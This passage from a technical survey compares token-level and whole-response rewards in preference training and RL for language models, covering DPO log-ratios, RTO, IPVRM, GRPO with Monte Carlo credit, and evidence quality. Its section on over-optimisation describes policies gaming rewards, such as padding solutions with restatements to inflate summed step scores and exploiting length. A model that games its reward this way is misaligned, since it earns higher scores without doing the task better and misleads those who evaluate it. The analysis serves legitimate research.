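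A small network gives every token in a sentence a positive weight, and the weights within each sentence add up to one. The network learns alongside the policy from the same training objective, without labels for which tokens matter. Chen and colleagues use the resulting shares to adjust the size of PPO's update at each token, so preserving the total score does not guarantee the same best policy.

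A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained with this method on Anthropic's HH data. GPT-4o-mini judged its responses better than those from ordinary preference training in about 53% of comparisons and worse in 36.5%. Against *SCAR*, the method won about 48% and lost 43%. The margins were smaller when a reward model was the judge.

The evidence for sentences as the best unit is mixed. Dividing the score only among tokens was more likely to make early training unstable when the learning rate was high. But in GPT-4o-mini's comparisons, the full method beat a version with only sentence shares by more (54.5% to 35.4%) than it beat one with only token weights (about 49% to 42%). With the second judge, the margin was larger over the version with only token weights.

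### The token rewards in a preference-trained policy

A policy trained with DPO contains a reward for every token, even though its training compares only whole responses. Rafailov and colleagues derive this reward from the usual objective of preference training, which maximises reward minus a KL penalty. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected value of that objective from prefix $s$ onward. At each prefix, the best policy chooses its next-token probabilities to maximise

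$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s_t)\left[r(s_t, a) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(a \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s_t)}\right]$$

where $s_{t+1}$ is the prefix with $a$ appended. The solution is

$$\pi^*(a \mid s_t) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s_t)\exp\left(\frac{r(s_t, a) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)}{\beta}\right)$$

and $V^*(s_t)$ has exactly the value that makes these probabilities sum to one:

$$V^*(s_t) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s_t)\exp\left(\frac{r(s_t, a) + V^*(s_{t+1})}{\beta}\right)$$

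Taking the logarithm of the solution gives the log-ratio reward:

$$\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, y_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

The log-ratio is thus the original reward plus a change in value. The value of a finished response is zero, so the intermediate values cancel and the log-ratios add up to the response's total reward minus $V^*(x)$. This last term depends only on the prompt and cancels when two responses are compared. Putting the sum into the Bradley-Terry model gives the DPO loss:

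$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^c \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^r \mid x)}\right)$$

A small example shows how a reward at the end of a response affects the values at earlier tokens. Suppose the reference model answers "17 × 24 =" by writing "4" or "3" with equal probability. After "4", it writes "08" or "18" with equal probability. The answer 408 earns 2, any other answer earns 0, and $\beta = 1$. The value is then 0.95 at the prompt and 1.43 after "4".

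| Response | Log-ratio of the first token | Log-ratio of the rest | Total | Reward minus 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 08 | +0.48 | +0.57 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 4, 18 | +0.48 | −1.43 | −0.95 | −0.95 |
| 3, … | −0.95 | 0 | −0.95 | −0.95 |

The "4" gets positive credit even in the wrong answer 418, because it could still have led to 408. A prefix tree gives credit in the same way, but $V^*$ weights good continuations more heavily than a plain average, which would be 1 after "4".

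The equation holds for the best policy $\pi^*$, but DPO only approximates that policy from a limited number of pairs. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the result with a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer. They changed the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the entry-level position to a management one. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO gave low rewards to the changed words and similar rewards to most of the others. This is only one edited text, like the overtime problem used to test log-ratios from demonstrations.

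### Using the log-ratios in PPO

In *DPO Meets PPO*, Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) use these token rewards to train another policy. Their method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), first trains a policy $\pi_{\text{DPO}}$ on the preference pairs. It then runs PPO from the original fine-tuned model with this reward at every token:

$$r_t = \beta_1 \log\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} - \beta_2 \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

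The last token also earns the score of a small standard reward model, which prevents extremely long or short responses.

It is not obvious why this should improve on DPO. If $\beta_1 = \beta_2$ and there is no extra score, the reference model cancels and the reward becomes $\beta_1\log(\pi_{\text{DPO}}/\pi)$. This is on-policy distillation with the DPO policy as the teacher, which can at best copy that policy exactly. Any improvement in the final objective must therefore come from the extra score or from unequal values of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$.

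Zhong and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. The table gives the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the style-adjusted win rate on Arena-Hard.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 13.2% | 9.2% |
| DPO | 17.4% | 13.2% |
| PPO with one reward | 19.5% | 16.2% |
| SimPO, a variant of DPO | 25.5% | 14.5% |
| RTO | 27.0% | 20.3% |

RTO also matched ordinary PPO with an eighth of the data, and it kept improving with more data after PPO had levelled off. But the PPO baseline used an 8-billion-parameter reward model, while RTO combined a DPO policy with a 1-billion-parameter reward model. The two methods therefore differed in the source of the reward as well as its density.

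Zhong and colleagues also prove that token rewards can greatly shorten the search for the best response. In their example with two possible tokens and three-token responses, a learner may have to try all 8 responses if it receives only the total reward for each, but at most 4 if it receives token rewards. The proof assumes that the learner receives the true reward of every token it tries, while preference pairs provide only an estimate of those rewards.

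### When only the total is trained

An implicit process reward model has the same log-ratio form but learns from correctness labels instead of comparisons. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives its loss. If $z$ is the sum of a response's log-ratios, the loss is $-\log \sigma(z)$ for a correct response and $-\log(1 - \sigma(z))$ for an incorrect one. Training needs no step labels or response pairs, and it can continue on the policy's new responses. It pushes $z$ above zero for correct responses and below zero for incorrect ones, whereas training on comparisons constrains only the difference between two responses' totals.

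Gao and colleagues object that training constrains only the sum of the token rewards, while the trainer later uses the individual rewards. If correct solutions usually put the answer in a box, the model can achieve a high total by making the box more likely, without learning anything about the steps before it. The objection applies equally to DPO, because although unlimited comparisons would determine its log-ratios, real training data covers only a tiny share of possible responses.

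Their repair, the Implicit Prefix-Value Reward Model (IPVRM), applies the final label at every prefix. After token $t$, the score is the average log-ratio so far:

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid s_i)}$$

Training pushes this score above a margin $m$ at every position of a correct response and below $-m$ at every position of an incorrect one. This doesn't assume that every step of a correct response is sound. If seven of ten responses with the same opening are correct, that opening gets seven positive labels and three negative ones. Without the margin, the best-fitting probability of a correct response from that opening would be 0.7. Gao and colleagues use a margin and equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses, so their scores are not probabilities.

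The reward for a token is still its log-ratio, the amount it adds to the sum of log-ratios. But training constrains the average log-ratio, and the sum can change while the average stays the same. If the average stays at 0.5 for 100 tokens, the predicted success doesn't change, but the sum rises by 50 and the tokens receive an average reward of 0.5. The repair therefore makes training match use more closely, but not exactly. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the token reward isn't a change in probability, and they standardise the sums before using them.

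The next table compares the implicit process reward model with IPVRM on two tasks. The first is finding the first wrong step in a solution from ProcessBench. The second is choosing the best of 4, 16 or 64 complete solutions, with results averaged over two sets of mathematics problems.

| Base model | Finding errors, implicit | Finding errors, IPVRM | Choosing solutions, implicit | Choosing solutions, IPVRM |
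|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 39.1 | 25.1% | 28.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 45.6 | 46.7% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9 | 34.0 | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0 | 38.3 | 20.3% | 20.7% |

On three of the four models, IPVRM was hardly better at choosing whole solutions but clearly better at finding errors. One would expect this if the original training had fitted the rewards for whole responses well but left the rewards for their parts poorly determined. ProcessBench solutions also differ in format from the training data, so some of the difference may come from better generalisation to new formats.

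Giving more weight to the labels on early prefixes raised the ProcessBench result on Qwen3-0.6B from 39.1 to 40.1 but lowered accuracy in choosing solutions to MATH-500 problems from 45.2% to 43.1%. Giving more weight to those on late prefixes had the opposite effects.

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues add the log-ratio credit to GRPO's usual weight. Unlike most reward models, theirs gives a log-ratio for every possible next token in one pass, including tokens the policy did not write. Their Distribution-Level RL (DistRL) uses these log-ratios to update the probabilities of the unwritten tokens too, if they were reasonably likely under the policy. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

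| Training signal | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer only | 14.5% | 33.5% | 4.2% | 9.8% |
| With log-ratios from DPO | 14.0% | 34.3% | 4.5% | 8.8% |
| With log-ratios from IPVRM | 16.3% | 36.3% | 4.7% | 9.9% |
| With IPVRM and DistRL | 16.7% | 37.7% | 4.8% | 10.3% |

Two of the four policies did worse with token rewards from DPO log-ratios than with a reward for the final answer alone. IPVRM improved the Qwen models by about 2 to 3 points and made little difference to the Llama models. In all of these runs, a program checked the answers. Preference pairs don't show whether the winner is correct, so a trainer would have to label the winner's prefixes with the result of the comparison, as Rashid and colleagues do.

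### Token weights in direct preference optimisation

The DPO loss sums the log-ratios of all tokens with equal weight. Two methods from 2026 change these weights instead of using the log-ratios as rewards in a second stage of training.

*Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) multiplies each token's log-ratio by a weight that changes during training. A small network computes the weight from the size of the log-ratio and from the reference model's uncertainty at that position, since the log-ratio is noisier where many next tokens are plausible. The weights average one over each response. Updating them matters because the important tokens change during training. In one run, only a third of the tokens in the top 20% by importance at the start were still in the top 20% at the end.

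With Llama-3-8B, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 40.8% to 50.6% and on Arena-Hard from 36.2% to 43.3%. But the MT-Bench score fell from 8.2 to 6.9, below the 7.9 the model scored before preference training. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that many sets of token rewards fit the same preferences, and they use the one that DPO produces.

Log-ratios may be less useful as weights when training updates only low-rank adapters. In *ARCA*, Lafuente-Mercado (2026) argues that adapters keep the policy so close to the reference model that the log-ratios become small and nearly equal. Rescaling them can produce almost uniform weights or exaggerate tiny differences. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless improved on DPO when they trained two smaller models with adapters, raising AlpacaEval 2 win rates by about 4 to 5 points.

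The other method addresses a fault of DPO, which lowers the probability of correct passages in a losing response along with the mistakes. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) calculates the parameter change that would make each losing token more likely. It compares this with the change that would make the winning response more likely, and with the average such change over all winners in the dataset. If the token's change points in the same direction as these, penalising the token would also make the winning response less likely, so the token gets a smaller weight. For a losing response that correctly calculates 17 × 20 = 340 but ends in 418, the aim is to penalise the final answer and spare the calculation.

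This improved the average over 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering by 0.97 points over DPO. The formula keeps every weight between 0.27 and 0.73, so even a token that conflicts strongly with the winning response gets a smaller penalty than in ordinary DPO. The method therefore reduces the total penalty on losing responses as well as redistributing it.

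## Whether denser rewards are worth their cost

Every kind of intermediate reward requires extra samples, labels, another network or longer training. A trainer could instead keep one reward per response and use the same resources to train on more responses. Intermediate rewards are worthwhile only if they work better than that alternative, and few experiments compare the two.

### A whole response as one action

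In preference training, the reward model scores only finished responses, and appending a token to a prefix has only one possible outcome. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, conclude that a trainer can treat the prompt as the only state and the whole response as a single action. The update for a response is then

$$(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = (R - b)\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

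Treating the whole response as one action gives REINFORCE with the same weight on every token, so it does not change the objective. It only removes the need to predict the value of each prefix. For 1,000 responses of 500 tokens each, the trainer needs 1,000 baselines instead of 500,000 value predictions, and it does not need a value network.

Ahmadian and colleagues expect noisy updates, the usual objection to a single weight, to matter less for language models because a fine-tuned model already concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each position. They tested this by running PPO on Llama-7B with different values of $\lambda$. The reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$, where the value network serves only as a baseline, and fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. In these runs, relying more on the value network to reduce noise lowered the reward.

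They then compared complete methods on summaries of Reddit posts and on Anthropic's HH dialogues. GPT-4 judged each policy's responses against reference summaries or the preferred responses in the dataset. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) is the common version of REINFORCE that uses the average reward of the other responses as its baseline.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia-6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia-6.9B | Dialogue, Llama-7B |
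|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Policy gradient with a learned baseline for each prefix | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE, one action per response | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, two responses per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

The comparison between the second and third rows is the most direct test of the one-action view. No longer modelling prefixes improved results by only 0.3 to 3.0 points. Much of PPO's deficit appears between the first two rows, which differ in clipping and in how much the algorithm relies on predicted values.

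Apart from the KL penalty, all these methods received one score per response. The results therefore show only that value predictions add little without intermediate rewards. A good token reward might still help, and Ahmadian and colleagues list intermediate rewards among the cases they did not study.

### How much data outcome labels need

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares how many examples a trainer needs with step rewards and with only total rewards. In the second case, the trainer has $N$ responses from a data-collecting policy $\pi_{\text{off}}$, each with only a total reward. It searches a given class $\mathcal{R}$ for the step-reward function $\hat r$ whose sums best fit those totals. It can then use $\hat r$ to fill in the missing step rewards on other responses and run any algorithm that needs them.

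Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected total of a policy and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ the total that the fitted function predicts. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every policy satisfies

$$\big|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)\big| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi, \pi_{\text{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and the symbol $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor. The theorem assumes that $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true reward function, that totals lie between 0 and 1, and that the responses are independent samples from $\pi_{\text{off}}$. The coverage term $C$ is the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{off}}$ take the same action in the same state.

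$C$ compares the policies at single steps rather than over whole trajectories. Suppose a route has 20 junctions, and the left and right roads from each one lead to the same next junction. The data-collecting policy turns at random, and the new policy always turns left. At each junction the new policy turns left twice as often, so $C$ is 2. But the new policy takes the all-left route $2^{20}$ times as often, or about a million, and a simpler analysis would use that number instead. Standard guarantees for step rewards also depend on $C$, so outcome labels need at most a polynomial factor more data than step rewards.

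For text, the two ratios are the same. The state is the prefix, so the state before the last token contains the whole response except that token. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose each of 20 tokens, $C$ is about a million. Outcome labels are still no worse than step labels in this sense, but both guarantees can require more data than anyone could collect. The bound also grows with length, so ten times as many steps could require 1,000 times as many responses.

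Jia and colleagues extend the analysis to preference pairs that follow the Bradley-Terry model, including DPO. Their guarantee covers the total reward predicted for each policy, not the rewards for individual steps, so it doesn't conflict with the fact that many reward functions fit the same comparisons. They conclude that any observed advantage of process supervision probably comes from limitations of the algorithms rather than a lack of information. Dense rewards could still help, because a practical algorithm may learn faster when its updates are less noisy.

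### The same comparison at equal updates, tokens and time

Zhang considers it an open question whether to use many responses with crude credit or fewer with precise credit, and conjectures that precise credit is more worthwhile on longer tasks. Four months after that survey's cutoff, Singh, Chen and colleagues published *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), a large test of the question on short mathematical solutions. They completed 1,668 training runs on six models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and wrote down each study's hypotheses and main comparisons before running it. They tested dense rewards on the four Qwen models.

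The main dense reward uses values estimated from sampled continuations, as in VinePPO, but with $k$ continuations from each of five fixed cuts in the solution. The method adds each segment's change in value to GRPO's usual weight. The baseline is GRPO with only the final reward, and both methods get the same budget of generated tokens, including the continuations.

With $k = 4$, continuations took 91% of the tokens, so the budget allowed only 50 updates of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 584 under GRPO. In the first five pairs of runs, the dense reward scored 1.5 points higher than GRPO at equal updates but 14.3 points lower at equal tokens. The next table gives the differences in accuracy from GRPO on held-out MATH problems for twelve more pairs.

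| Continuations per cut | Share of tokens spent on them | Equal updates | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | +1.4 | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| 2 | 83% | +1.8 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 4 | 91% | +1.0 | −14.9 | −7.8 |

The gap is smaller at equal training time because the policy generates the continuations but doesn't train on them. With the same number of tokens, a run took 0.14 hours with four continuations per cut and 0.43 hours with GRPO.

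Using fewer continuations helped because the extra ones added little information. At $k = 4$, randomness in the continuations accounted for only 4% of the update's average squared size, so most of the noise came from other sources, which more continuations couldn't reduce.

At equal tokens, the deficit was 8 to 10 points on the three Qwen3 models, with three pairs of runs per model. Part of the 14-point deficit on Qwen2.5-1.5B comes from the 380-token limit. Before training, 73% of its solutions reached that limit, so a policy could improve just by learning to finish, and GRPO had far more updates to learn this. With a 768-token limit, the deficit was 6.6 points.

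At this longer limit, Singh and colleagues also trained four dense methods for as long as GRPO took to use up its token budget, running each method with eight seeds.

| Method | Difference from GRPO |
|---|---|
| Four continuations per cut | −3.3 |
| One continuation per cut | −1.1 |
| VinePPO-style credit, with four optimiser steps per batch | −1.1 |
| Two continuations per cut, also used as training responses | −5.2 |

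The result for one continuation per cut is uncertain, with an interval from 2.8 points behind to 0.5 ahead. The last row adapts an idea from SPO-tree and TreeRL, which train on the sampled branches instead of discarding them. This uses the extra tokens but makes every update larger. An iteration took 45 seconds, compared with 6 for GRPO. Reusing samples had looked promising in earlier pilots with three seeds, where it raised the accuracy of the four-continuation reward by 7.7 points at equal tokens but lowered GRPO's by 5.9.

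These results are strong evidence against adding continuations to short solutions, but they don't refute the published methods in their own settings. VinePPO, which beat PPO even in training time, places its cuts at reasoning steps, uses nine continuations and starts from models already fine-tuned on the task. Results on solutions of up to 768 tokens also provide little evidence about Zhang's conjecture for responses of 20,000 tokens, although continuations take more compute as responses get longer.

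### A gradient test that favoured the wrong reward

A full training comparison takes a lot of compute, so researchers sometimes check a dense reward on a fixed batch first. They compute the update it would produce and compare it with a separate estimate of the direction that raises accuracy. The Monte Carlo reward did very well on this test. Singh and colleagues compared only the part of each update that reweighting whole responses could not produce, and found a cosine of 0.84. The cosine fell to about zero when they shuffled the same rewards within each response.

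Training gave a different result in a separate experiment with 32 updates per run. Adding the reward with a small weight left accuracy within 3 points of GRPO's over 14 seeds. Adding it with a weight of 5 lowered accuracy by 12.4 points.

A second test also accounts for noise. If $u$ is the update and $\hat h$ the estimated direction of improvement, the efficiency is

$$\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}\,\langle u, \hat h\rangle\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|u\|^2}$$

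The four-continuation reward was 1.56 times as efficient as GRPO per update, but only 0.145 times as efficient per generated token. The per-token estimate ranked the three Monte Carlo rewards correctly, but it overestimated the accuracy reached with every reward Singh and colleagues checked, by 0.8 to 1.8 points on average. That error is as large as many published gains. The test describes one step from the initial policy, but the policy changes over the many steps of training.

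### What carries over to preference training

Singh and colleagues trained only on problems with checkable answers. Most token rewards learned from preferences take much less compute, because a reward model or a DPO policy can score every token in one pass over the finished response, without the 91% of tokens used for continuations. Continuations are needed only if the trainer completes prefixes and scores the endings with a reward model.

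The closest experiment to a learned token reward used a critic, a simple regression that predicts success from the policy's internal state at each prefix and needs no continuations. Over 24 seeds on Qwen2.5-1.5B, crediting each segment with the change in predicted success lowered accuracy by 0.4 points at equal tokens, while using the predictions only as a baseline raised it by 0.7. Fitting the critic lengthened training by nearly a quarter, and at equal training time the two versions trailed GRPO by 1.2 and 0.7 points, respectively.

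This critic was also much less accurate than the continuations. It explained only about a quarter of the variation in prefix values, based on the study's error figures. A large reward model might do better on preference data, so although the result is a warning that removing continuations does not guarantee a gain, it is not an estimate of what preference-based methods achieve.

Partial rewards are especially helpful when the policy rarely earns the final reward, but preference training seldom has this problem. A preference reward model gives almost every response a different score, so a group of responses almost always provides some signal. The milestones that Clay and colleagues used on a single AIME problem helped because the policy so rarely earned the final reward, and the researchers call their milestone reward idealised, since they could write it for that one problem. The main remaining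 argument for token rewards is that they reduce noise, and noise matters less for a reply of 100 tokens than for a long proof.

### More rewards to exploit

A policy over-optimises a reward when it keeps raising the score without getting better at the task. This seems to have happened in the runs with a weight of 5. Accuracy fell from 25% to 12%, the randomness of the policy's output nearly tripled, and the policy's divergence from the initial policy was about 30 times that of the low-weight runs. The cosine with the estimated direction of improvement stayed above 0.96 throughout, so the test would not have revealed the problem.

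These runs used no learned reward model, so a reward model's errors cannot explain the failure. Singh and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher than in their main studies, where they found that the higher rate harmed every method over longer training. The high weight may therefore have destabilized training that already used an aggressive learning rate.

Learned token rewards add a risk that these runs did not have. A 500-token response gets 500 predictions instead of one, and a policy can repeat tokens that the network scores too highly. The risk depends partly on how the trainer combines the rewards. Suppose a judge scores each step of a solution from 0 to 1, and the trainer adds the scores. One solution has steps worth 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, and another has four steps worth 0.8 each. The second has the higher sum, 3.2 against 2.9. But if the policy pads the first solution with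 six restatements of the question worth 0.9 each, its sum rises to 8.3.

PURE, a 2025 method in Zhang's survey, bases credit on the minimum step reward instead. The padded solution then still scores 0.2 and the other scores 0.8. But one step that the judge wrongly marks down determines the whole score, and a policy can keep its minimum high by leaving out difficult steps. Rewarding changes in value, as VinePPO does, also removes the benefit of padding if the value estimates are accurate.

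Chen and colleagues warn in *S2T-RLHF* against dividing the score too finely, but they also attribute length bias, the concentration of reward in a few places and occasional collapses in training partly to the use of a single score.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues observed length exploitation with token rewards, and Wiliński and colleagues observed it with one reward per response. Token rewards that add up to the original score create no new way to raise that score, but they may help the policy find an existing way sooner. This may be why RED sometimes raised the learned score without improving GPT-4's evaluation of the responses. Token rewards that change the total, such as separately normalised segment rewards, can introduce new ways to exploit the reward.

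### Weak points in the evidence

Most evidence for preference-based token rewards consists of win rates judged by language models, which can favour long answers. Ahmadian and colleagues compared eight policies trained on Llama-7B, whose average response length ranged from 17 tokens for PPO to 104 for DPO. The win rate rose with each increase in length, from 32.0% for PPO to 64.1% at about 60 tokens, then fell slightly to 61.9% for DPO. The very short answers may really have been worse, but the effects of quality and length can't be separated in these results, and the researchers did not check GPT-4's judgments against human ones. Length-adjusted win rates reduce this problem, but some comparisons between token and whole-response rewards don't report them.

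Few researchers repeat their training runs. Of the papers Zhang audited in detail, only one of 15 on reasoning and nine of 27 on agents reported repeated runs. Singh and colleagues show that results from a small number of runs can mislead. They tested a method that selects training problems the policy is predicted to solve about half the time. On Qwen3-1.7B, the method gained 1.0 point over six seeds, with an interval that excluded zero, but it showed no gain over 18 new seeds.

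On Qwen3-0.6B, the same method's gain varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. With that much variation, measuring a gain to within 1 point takes about a dozen pairs of runs. Many reported advantages of token rewards are between 1 and 3 points and come from a single pair of runs.

A higher score also does not prove that the rewards contained useful information. Clay and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B can improve at mathematics from random rewards if the training prompts cover only mathematics. Random rewards can reinforce answers the model already tends to give. Under similar conditions, an OLMo 3 model's grade-school mathematics score fell from 86% to about 32%. A comparison with shuffled or random token rewards, as Cao and colleagues made for their critic, would rule out this explanation for a higher score, but these experiments do not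 routinely include one.

Tuning the baseline can matter as much as changing the reward. On Qwen3-0.6B, doubling GRPO's learning rate raised accuracy by 1.9 points, as much as selecting the training problems did. The same change lowered accuracy by about 3 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B, so each model needs its own tuning.

PPO is the usual baseline in preference training, but it did worse than one-action REINFORCE in all three of Ahmadian and colleagues' comparisons, although the largest gap came from a PPO policy that wrote 17-token replies and was probably badly tuned. ABC and RED beat PPO on learned reward scores in the papers that introduced them, but part of such a gain may only make up for an inaccurate value network. A stricter test would tune both token rewards and RLOO, then compare them over several seeds with the same reward model and equal training time.
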